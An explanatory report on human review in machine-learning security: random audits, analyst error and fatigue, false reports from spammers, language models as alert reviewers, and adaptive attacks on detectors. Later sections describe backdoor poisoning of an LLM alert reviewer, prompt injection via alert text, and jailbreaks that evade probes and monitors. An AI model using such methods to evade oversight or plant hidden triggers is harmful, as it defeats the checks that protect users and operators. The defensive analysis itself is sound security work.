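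Suppose AI² had set aside 20 of its 200 daily cases for random users. After 12 weeks, analysts would have reviewed 1,680 random cases. If they had found no attacks, up to 0.18% of the remaining users could still have been attackers, or about seven a day. The platform had only about five reported attacks a day in the last week, so the system could still have been missing more attacks than it caught.

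The company can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some files more often, such as those just below the cut-off, and weighting the answers to correct for this. A file that had a one in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 files in the estimate. But every file must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the data.

The company should also compare its rule with very simple methods, such as random selection or ranking by the number of alerts. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for security data, reports a test on 1.59 million alerts, combined into 47,064 groups by computer, type of alert and five-minute period. Analysts could review about a quarter of the groups. The quarter selected by the model's ranking included only 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks, while ranking by the number of alerts alone included 42.4%. Random selection would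 have included about 25%, so the model's ranking was worse than chance. The model received only the type of alert and a rough count, and CT0 limits the negative result to such inputs.

A ranking like that would also harm retraining, because if analysts rarely see attacks, the next model trains almost entirely on clean examples. *STRAL* (2026), which studies how alert screening should adapt, lists earlier work on selective labelling, drift and systems that learn when to leave a decision to a person. In all such designs, the current ranking determines which cases are reviewed, so its faults can carry over into the next ranking.

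### Analysts as a defence against adversarial examples and planted samples

The systems so far look for fraud, malware and intrusions, but analysts could also help against attacks on the classifier itself. In a 2019 review, David Miller, Xiang and Kesidis point out that some published adversarial digits would look suspicious to a person monitoring the system. Miller, Hu and colleagues had already argued in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) that an attack becomes a chance to correct the classifier if a person labels the altered input differently and the two labels can be compared.

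For an adversarial example, the analyst supplies the right label and the company adds the example to the training set. If an attacker has padded malware with text from office software, the analyst labels the file malicious, and the retrained classifier should rely less on the padding. If a planted training sample has a false label, correcting the label may be enough. But if the sample is a strange spam message written to spoil the filter, training on it does harm even with the correct label, "spam". Miller, Hu and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer "unknown", which keeps the sample out of training.

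The attacker can exploit the selection rule, however. If the company always asks analysts about the most uncertain files, he can submit files that lie on the classifier's boundary. Analysts then spend their time on his files, and even correct answers can shift the boundary in a direction he prefers.

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested this with a classifier that separates handwritten fives from sixes. The classifier started with ten labelled digits and chose one more to be labelled in each round. Before each choice, the attacker added one image to the unlabelled pool. The attacker made candidates by altering existing digits until they lay on the classifier's current decision boundary, then picked the one whose label would help the classifier least. Some of the images looked like a five and a six on top of each other.

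Uncertainty sampling was the best rule without an attack but the worst under one, when it selected the attacker's image every time. Random selection performed well under attack but less well without one. A third rule, which selected the sample whose label was expected to improve the classifier most, resisted the attack at first but eventually produced a worse boundary, partly because it selected too many samples from one class.

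The best compromise was to choose between the rules at random, using the rule based on expected improvement with probability $p$ and uncertainty sampling otherwise. Without an attack, the mixtures all performed about equally well, but under attack the results improved as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75. At $p = 0.75$, uncertainty sampling makes only about ten of every 40 choices, so the attacker can no longer count on filling the whole queue.

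This experiment directly tests an attack on the selection rule, but it only partly tests the proposal. The attacker targeted uncertainty sampling, and one who knew about the mixture might choose other samples. The experiment also had no detector to flag the attacker's images. A second classifier, trained on all the data, labeled images in place of the analyst, and it could not answer "unknown" even for images that a person might have refused to label. In 2023, *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* still described the effect of adversarial attacks on active learning as a subject with much left to explore.

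The malware company can still use the main idea. It could divide each day's 80 reviews among several rules, choose some of the files at random, and limit how many come from one account. An attacker who submits a large number of borderline files would then use up only part of the day's reviews, and the unusual volume would give analysts a reason to examine his account.

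## How analyst review goes wrong

Active learning depends on correct answers, but most of the experiments in the previous section assumed them by using stored labels in place of a person. *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts* (2018), published by France's cybersecurity agency, criticises other research for treating human labellers as oracles. Brad Miller and colleagues likewise point out that an account of Google's system for catching malicious adverts doesn't cover how reviewers' mistakes affected the system.

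### Wrong labels

Suppose an analyst reviews 200 files, of which 10 are attacks, and recognises 90% of the attacks and 95% of the clean files. On average, she correctly labels 9 attacks and mislabels 9.5 clean files as attacks. About half of her 18.5 attack labels are wrong, even though almost 95% of all her labels are right. When Brad Miller and colleagues gave their simulated reviewers the same error rates, detection fell noticeably.

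The company can't see these errors in its records because each file has only one answer. A second review gives it another answer to compare with the first. The table shows the average results if analysts make mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Reviews | Attacks found (of 10) | Clean files labelled as attacks | Share of attack labels that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One analyst | 200 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 51% |
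| A second analyst checks only the attack labels | 219 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Two analysts check everything and a third settles disagreements | 420 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 12% |

Double-checking only the attack labels adds 9% to the work and removes nearly all the false ones, but it loses almost one more real attack. In practice, both kinds of double review will work less well than this because analysts tend to mislabel the same files. For example, if five of the clean files are installers that any analyst would mistake for malware, adding more analysts won't correct their labels.

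The company can also mix in test files whose status it already knows. If an analyst recognises a share $d$ of the test attacks, labels a share $f$ of the clean test files as attacks, and labels a share $q$ of the ordinary files as attacks, then the true share of attacks among the ordinary files is about

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

In the example this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5%, which is correct. The method estimates roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones, and it needs many test files. If the analyst makes five mistakes on 100 clean test files, $f$ could be from about 2% to 11%, so the estimated share of attacks could be from 8% down to zero. With 50 mistakes on 1,000 test files, the range for the share of attacks narrows to about 3% to 6%.

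### Right answers without good reasons

Real error rates are harder to find. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's systems and sorts the alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each of six past alarms from the centre was real and to write down why, using their everyday tools.

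The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), including 19 of 24 on the two cases the researchers list as real attacks. But only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about a developer's network traffic, but only one could explain what had set it off.

An analyst who dismisses alarms because the traffic feels normal may miss an attack that feels the same. If analysts write down their reasons, a second reviewer can check them, and the company can look for reasons that merely repeat the alarm. One such answer in the study was "Suspected Botnet", the alarm's own name. The three analysts who did best compared several log fields with the centre's database of devices. More experienced or confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. Many analysts complained of missing information, though nearly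 all of it was in the logs or the database.

The 83% comes from six cases of varying difficulty that the researchers chose from one centre, so it is not a general accuracy rate. The paper also labels a Windows connectivity check a false alarm in its list of cases but a true alarm in a footnote, so the correct answer for that case is not entirely clear.

### Fatigue and ambiguous alarms

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. A lead analyst they interviewed said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them.

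The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two things. Sometimes the detector is wrong. More often, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, it has found what it was built to find, but the activity is legitimate. They call this a benign trigger. For example, a detector may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Another company set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a "drop table", because the phrase is also a database command. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, because it also caught real attacks.

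This matters when analysts' answers become training labels. If an analyst marks the Java alarm as false, the next detector may learn to ignore outdated Java everywhere, including where an attacker is exploiting it. The malware company could let analysts record that an alarm was correct but the activity was permitted, and apply that answer only to the customer concerned.

Alahmadi and colleagues argue that checking so many alarms causes burnout and eventually makes analysts insensitive to them. They cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, where one security team passed on an alarm about the malware and another took no action. But their own evidence is what practitioners told them, and they did not measure whether analysts miss more attacks as false alarms increase.

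Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, recorded how ten analysts at a large financial company labelled outgoing emails over eight working days. Each analyst labelled 20 emails a day, deciding whether the sender might be leaking company data. Each day's set consisted of 14 emails that a model ranked as most suspicious, three that it classified with low confidence and three chosen at random. For privacy reasons, the analysts saw subject lines and attachment names but not the text of the emails.

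Five of the analysts labelled the same emails and trained one model together. Their agreement tended to fall over the eight days, and their model did no better than the models other analysts trained alone. Chung and colleagues suggest that the five came to agree less because they had no feedback and did not consult one another, and that some may have lost motivation. Long hours are an unlikely cause, because labelling 20 emails took about ten minutes.

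When the study's six models gave yes-or-no labels, they caught from 2% to 99% of the suspicious emails in the test set. The area under the precision versus detection rate curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was between 0.56 and 0.65 for all six. The models therefore ranked emails about equally well but used very different thresholds for labeling them suspicious.

The share of the model's top 14 emails that analysts called suspicious rose from 16% on the first day to 31% on the last. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that the models improved. The analysts may also have become more willing to call an email suspicious. If the share of suspicious labels rises among the three random emails too, the analysts' standards have probably changed.

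The malware company can use test files to tell fatigue from disagreement. An analyst who misses more test attacks late in a shift, and spends less time on each file, is probably tired and needs fewer files or fewer repeats of the same alarm. If analysts do well on the test files but disagree more and more about ordinary ones, they need to discuss the disputed files and agree on a rule. A shorter queue won't help much with this. Chung and colleagues recommend training sessions for such discussions.

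### Files that nobody labels

Even a perfect analyst can label only the files she sees. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how this affected Gmail, which learned from its users' reports. Users report only the mistakes they notice. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Many users also hardly ever open their spam folder, so they rarely report legitimate mail that was wrongly marked as spam.

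Suppose a new family of malware reaches the company at a rate of 120 files a week, and the classifier gives each file a 2% chance of being malicious, so none of them is among the 80 files that analysts review each day. If the company leaves unreviewed files out of training, the next classifier has no examples of the family and will probably give it similar scores. If the company labels unreviewed files benign, each week adds 120 wrong labels to the training data, and the next classifier gives the family even lower scores.

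The company's records overstate the classifier's detection rate. If analysts confirm ten other attacks in a week and the classifier had flagged nine of them, the recorded rate is 90%. With the 120 unseen files included, the rate is 9/130, or about 7%.

A random audit, like the one suggested earlier for AI², can measure the gap. Suppose 3,500 files a day pass the classifier without review, and analysts check 20 of them at random. After 50 days they have checked 1,000 files and can expect to have found about five from the new family. If they find exactly five, the company can estimate that 0.5% of the files it passes are malware, or about 18 a day. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 41 a day, but it is enough to show that something is wrong. The five files can also go into the training set as the first correctly labelled examples of the family.

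Analyst error does more damage in an audit than in the ordinary queue, because attacks are rarer among the audited files. An analyst who wrongly labels 5% of clean files as attacks would produce about 50 false attack labels in 1,000 audited files, compared with four or five correct ones. The company would then estimate that 5.4% of the files it passes are malware, about 11 times the true figure. To avoid this, a second analyst should check every attack label, and a third should check those the second confirms. This takes only about 60 extra reviews and removes nearly all the false labels. If each analyst recognises 90% of attacks, all three will recognise only 73% of them, so the company should divide the final count by 0.73.

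### False reports from attackers

Spammers can press Gmail's "not spam" button too. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spam groups tried to shift the filter in their favour by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say how far any of them moved the filter.

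Such a campaign can show up as a large share of reports from a small group of accounts or internet addresses, or as a change in the retrained filter's decisions. Bursztein recommends running the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and comparing their decisions before launch. He also suggests requiring every new filter to pass a "golden" test set of known attacks and normal messages. The comparison can reveal a change that the golden set misses, for instance if the set has no messages like the spammers'. The golden set needs the same protection from contamination as a clean reference.

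Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user. If the $n$-th report counts for $1/n$, then 100 reports from one account count as about 5.2. But 100 reports from 100 accounts still count as 100, and he notes that limits on accounts and addresses have helped create a black market in both. A limit therefore works better if it applies to something attackers can't easily buy, such as a long history of honest reports.

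Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues had already described the general problem in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014). They argue that security needs active learning more than most fields do, because attackers keep changing their methods and analysts must keep supplying new labels. But active learning also introduces new weaknesses and makes some existing ones worse. One likely reason is that each answer carries more weight when there are few of them. Eight false answers are 10% of the labels from a day with 80 reviews, but about 0.1% of a day's 7,200 files. They set out open problems and propose software for studying them.

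The false answers could come from someone inside the company. David Miller and colleagues include insiders among those who may corrupt a training set that was once clean. Having a second analyst check the answers makes this harder, but it helps less if the labels are correct and the attacker has tampered with the files instead. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered samples so that a selection rule would be likely to choose them for labelling. They report attack success rates of up to 94% with changes that annotators did not notice.

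### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can read every alarm before an analyst does and close those that look harmless. Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive in a day, 10 of them real, and an analyst needs ten minutes for each. If the model recognises 95% of the attacks and closes 90% of the false alarms, about 109 alarms reach the analysts, and their work falls from 167 hours to 18. But the model also closes one real attack every two days, on average. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because this model is 90% accurate, while one that closed every alarm would be 99% accurate.

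A language model can also save time by choosing what people label. *Improved Labeling of Security Defects in Code Review by Active Learning* reports simulations in which a fine-tuned model selected comments from code reviews. The selection contained 13 times as many discussions of possible security defects as a random sample of the same size, but this figure doesn't measure how many defects the model missed. When a model closes alarms without review, the attacks it misses also go uncounted. Alarms may also contain text written by an attacker, who could use it to inject instructions.

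The reviewer model may itself be poisoned. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, November 2025) tested this with two small open models and short, invented alerts. The clean dataset had 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts. The poisoned version added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign.

| Training | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts called benign, Qwen |
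|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models perform well in general but have a complete blind spot for one user, Alice. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoned models called every alert benign. Since 85% of the clean dataset is benign, such a model would score about 85% and would also dismiss all of Alice's alerts. The untrained Qwen model scored 17.3% and the poisoned models scored 82.7%. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign on the same test set. The paper doesn't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, a figure that would show which explanation is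 right.

Under either explanation, a team that looked only at the rise in accuracy from about 18% to 82.7% could have adopted a reviewer that dismissed real attacks. The malware company can test for both faults by giving a model the same malicious alert under many user names. A model that dismisses the alert under every name is useless, but if it dismisses the alert only for Alice, it may have a backdoor.

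This test works only if the company correctly guesses which part of the alert acts as the trigger. Random audits of closed alerts don't require this guess, but they may take a long time to reach an alert from a particular user. The company could therefore have analysts regularly check at least one closed alert from every account.

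## Judging whether the filter holds against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who did nothing to avoid the detector. Attackers who know about it do far better. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten image detectors they examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for language models, with attacks succeeding over 90% of the time against three prompt detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth.

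Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed probes for Gemini, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work by Nasr and colleagues as an argument that doing so is extremely hard, if not impossible.

### How to run the test

The malware company therefore has to attack its own detector, or pay somebody else to. A useful test has five parts:

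1. Write down what the attacker knows, what he sees after each attempt and how many attempts he gets.
2. Set the threshold on clean samples before running any attack.
3. Attack the detector and the model it protects together.
4. Include kinds of attack that nobody used to build the detector.
5. Report the worst result beside the average.

Even a good detector fails against enough attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Vassilev and colleagues report in their NIST taxonomy (2025) that attackers without inside knowledge of a classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade it. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only its final output.

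Nasr and colleagues do not tightly limit the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours. The company may still want to know how much effort an attack takes, so it could report the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

Carlini and Wagner save some work by first testing a strong attack from someone unaware of the detector. If it succeeds, there is no need to test better-informed attackers. If it fails, they test an attacker who knows everything. If that attacker also fails, less informed ones should fail too. An attacker who knows the detector's design but not its parameters needs testing only if the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

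However, a detector can look fairly robust just because the attack on it was weak. In Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on one of the scores from Feinman and colleagues, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images, but a revised version of the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The company sets the threshold first so that it can't raise the detection rate afterwards by accepting more false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. They tested the extra output class proposed by Grosse and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a dataset Grosse and colleagues had made no claims about. At a threshold that caught 70% of attacks, it also flagged 40% of clean images, even though the attacker didn't know about the detector.

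Testing the detector and the classifier separately can overstate or understate how much malware gets past both. Suppose the detector misses 30% of altered malware and the classifier accepts 40% of it. Multiplying these rates gives 12%, but the true share could be anything from zero to 30%, and an informed attacker will look for files that pass both. The company should count an attempt as successful only if the file passes both and still works as malware. For language models, people should check a sample of the successes and failures, because Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic graders can also be fooled.

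People are also useful as attackers. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This result pools many people's efforts, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the automated attack, but a company with many attackers also faces their combined efforts.

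The results from Kramár and colleagues show why the worst case should be reported alongside the average. The table gives the share of attacks missed by the probe they selected, a second probe designed by automated search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Kind of attack | In the probes' training data | Selected probe | Probe from automated search | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
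|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | Yes | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Spread over several turns | Yes | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Long | No | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as a story | No | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Average | | 16.5% | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| Worst | | 42.5% | 32.1% | 20.7% |

The two probes have nearly the same average, but their worst results are ten points apart and come from different kinds of attack. An attacker who finds the kind of attack that works best against a probe will use it every time, so the average matters little in that case. Even 42.5% probably underestimates how often a persistent attacker would get past the probe, because the model that rewrote the requests had only one try at each and no feedback.

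### A good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any robust detector can be turned into a robust but very slow classifier. This gives a quicker way to check whether a claimed result is plausible.

Let $d$ measure the distance between two inputs, and let $x$ be a clean input with the correct label $y$. A classifier is robust on $x$ at distance $r$ if it gives the label $y$ to every input within $r$ of $x$. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it gives $x$ the label $y$ and either gives that label to or rejects each other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting the clean input counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

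Given such a detector, the new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ first, but

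$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector can only output $y$ or reject at that distance, and it accepted $x'$, so the label is $y$. The new classifier is therefore robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

An example on a line shows why the distance halves. The clean input is at 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 8. The detector labels inputs correctly up to 3, rejects them from there to 8 and gives wrong labels beyond 8. If the attacker moves the input to 4, the search covers 0 to 8 and can find only correct labels. If he moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and may find a wrong one.

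The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. The detector runs the classifier on $\hat x$ and searches for any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that gets a different label. It rejects $\hat x$ if it finds one, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

The clean input $x$ passes, because everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it has the label $y$. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ to $\hat x$, and the detector accepts $\hat x$ with a wrong label, then everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ must have that wrong label. But the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so it would need both the correct label and the wrong one, which is impossible. The detector therefore either rejects $\hat x$ or labels it correctly. This half of the proof needs a halfway point to exist, which it does for the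 usual measures of change to an image.

Both constructions are far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to four steps in either direction, the number of images to search is $9^{3072}$, which has more than 2,900 digits. A clever search would not have to try them all, but Tramèr considers the problem intractable for neural networks.

### What published detectors were claiming

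Tramèr gives a hypothetical example in which a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists that gets 90% right against changes of up to 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, trained without extra data, got about 79% right. The detector's designers have therefore either made an unrecognised breakthrough in classification or overestimated their detector.

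They could object that the implied classifier is slow, and that unlimited computing time might make robust classification easy. Tramèr can't rule this out but doubts it, because classifiers seem to lack data rather than computing time. Those trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images already classify all of those images correctly, but still make many mistakes on new attacked images.

He then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added them up:

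$$\text{share handled correctly} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{classifier's error})$$

For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves at least 56%. The best classifier at half the distance got 10%. The table shows five detectors from earlier sections.

| Detector | Data | Share handled correctly, as claimed | Best classifier at half the distance |
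|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | At least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | At least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |

Most of the 14 papers tested a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as if they held for every attack of the same size. The figures may be accurate for the attacks tested, but they can't be trusted for an attacker who chooses his own attack.

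Results for detectors with mathematically proven rates closely match the theorem's prediction. The best proven classifier he lists got 39% of CIFAR-10 images right against changes of up to 4/255, and a proven detector handled 37% correctly against changes of up to 8/255.

### What the theorem does not cover

The proof needs a limit on how far the attacker can change an input, and a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in sequence never move the input farther than the sum of their sizes. Many attacks don't meet both conditions. Tramèr gives the example of a patch stuck onto an image, where the size of the change is the number of adjacent pixels covered. Two patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but no single small patch has the same effect as both. A malware author can add unlimited padding, and a person who writes a jailbreak usually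 doesn't start from a clean prompt. For these attacks, the theorem is not evidence for or against a claimed detection rate.

The proof also doesn't cover injected training samples, because it assumes a finished detector and lets the attacker change only the detector's input. Filters for training data have failed against informed attackers too, such as Koh and colleagues.

The theorem also doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. A detector fails Tramèr's definition if one bad input exists within $\varepsilon$, even if finding it would take an attacker a year. A filter that turns an hour's work into a month's may be worth having, but its developers should then report the time and money an attack takes instead of a detection rate.

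### Keeping the parameters secret

The evidence suggests that keeping a detector's parameters secret helps less than defenders often hope. In the 2017 study, an attacker who built his own density detector from 5% of the MNIST training data evaded the real one with changes no larger than those needed when the parameters were known. 90% of the attack images made on a separately trained copy still worked against the detector that switches off random units.

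Hiding the design as well may help a little. MELON, a detector of injected instructions, runs a language model twice and compares its actions. Attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of how MELON works, and 95% of the time with it.

Activation watermarking, first published in March 2026, gives each operator a secret that an attacker cannot reproduce by training a similar detector. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, use a secret key to draw a random direction $w$ in the space of the model's activations. They then fine-tune the model so that its activations point along $w$ when it writes something harmful and away from $w$ otherwise, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. To check a response, the operator computes

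$$c_t = \frac{h_t^\top w}{\|h_t\|\,\|w\|}$$

for each token, where $h_t$ is the list of activations, and averages the results with more weight on later tokens. The value is 1 if the activations point exactly along $w$ and −1 if they point the opposite way. An ordinary probe has to find a direction that already exists in the model, so anyone who trains another probe will find something similar. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an attacker who practises on his own key learns much less about the operator's.

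Aremu and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using one automated jailbreak method in two ways. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker practises on a substitute |
|---|---:|---:|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
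| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The paper emphasises the last column, where watermarking more than halves the evasion rate. But an informed attacker can choose to ignore the monitor. If the two columns are comparable, ignoring it would let him evade watermarking 68% of the time. His best rates against the other monitors are 88% to 93%, so watermarking still has an advantage, but a smaller one. The text monitors may be even weaker than the table suggests, because the attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard when he could have used the monitors themselves, which are both publicly available.

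Practising on several keys didn't help the attacker. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 got past four keys, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth key. That is about the same rate as after practising on one key, though 16 cases are too few for a reliable comparison.

The method reduces accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the seven benchmarks tested. It also assumes that the attacker never learns what the monitor flagged. Refusing a flagged request reveals that it was flagged, so the results apply only to silent monitoring, where the operator investigates afterwards.

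### Query limits, account closures and layers

A limit on queries makes it harder to practise on the real system. If typical attacks need up to 1,000 queries, a limit of 10,000 a day would do little, while a limit of 20 might do a lot. But an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, or practise on his own copy of the system, where the limit doesn't apply. Hiding the scores doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the participants in the competition got past every defence with limited information and feedback.

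Closing accounts makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying. If the detector catches 95% of attempts and the company closes an account after one alarm, an attacker needs 20 accounts on average for one success. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who submits 1,000 clean files a year would have a 63% chance of losing their account to a false alarm within the year.

If false alarms were independent, waiting for three alarms among 20 files would almost never affect a clean account, but a publisher with one odd installer may set off the same alarm every week. With this rule, the attacker would also need only about seven accounts per success. Kramár and colleagues mention that their probes can supplement measures aimed at users. People can often evade monitoring across conversations by splitting up a task, as noted earlier, which suggests that such measures also have limits.

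Combining detectors helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones. An informed attacker looks for attacks that all of them miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and conclude that adding more does not solve the problem. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

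Anthropic's combined probe and classifier withstood people hired to break it better than the company's earlier systems did, which suggests that breaking it takes more effort but doesn't show that it is unbreakable.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's guidelines do not set a target detection rate. They describe detecting adversarial examples as about as hard as defending against them, citing Tramèr's theorem, and favour testing with adaptive attacks. They do not list detection among the three approaches that have held up against evasion, which are training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, averaging predictions over random noise, and mathematically verifying the model.

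NIST is more positive about detecting poisoned data. It lists methods for cleaning a training set before training, and says developers can then protect the cleaned data with records of its origin and integrity. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but the model may already be in use by then.

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is binding but covers only high-risk systems, so the malware company would first have to check whether its classifier is one. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5* page, such systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Prompt injection isn't listed, though it may count as an input designed to make a model make a mistake.

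The paragraph sets no detection rate, false positive rate or type of attacker for the test. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, could supply some of these details. Its summary on iTeh's site repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word and says the standard will include both organisational and technical solutions.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and so includes Article 15, which is in section 2. AI components of certain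 large EU computer systems have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).
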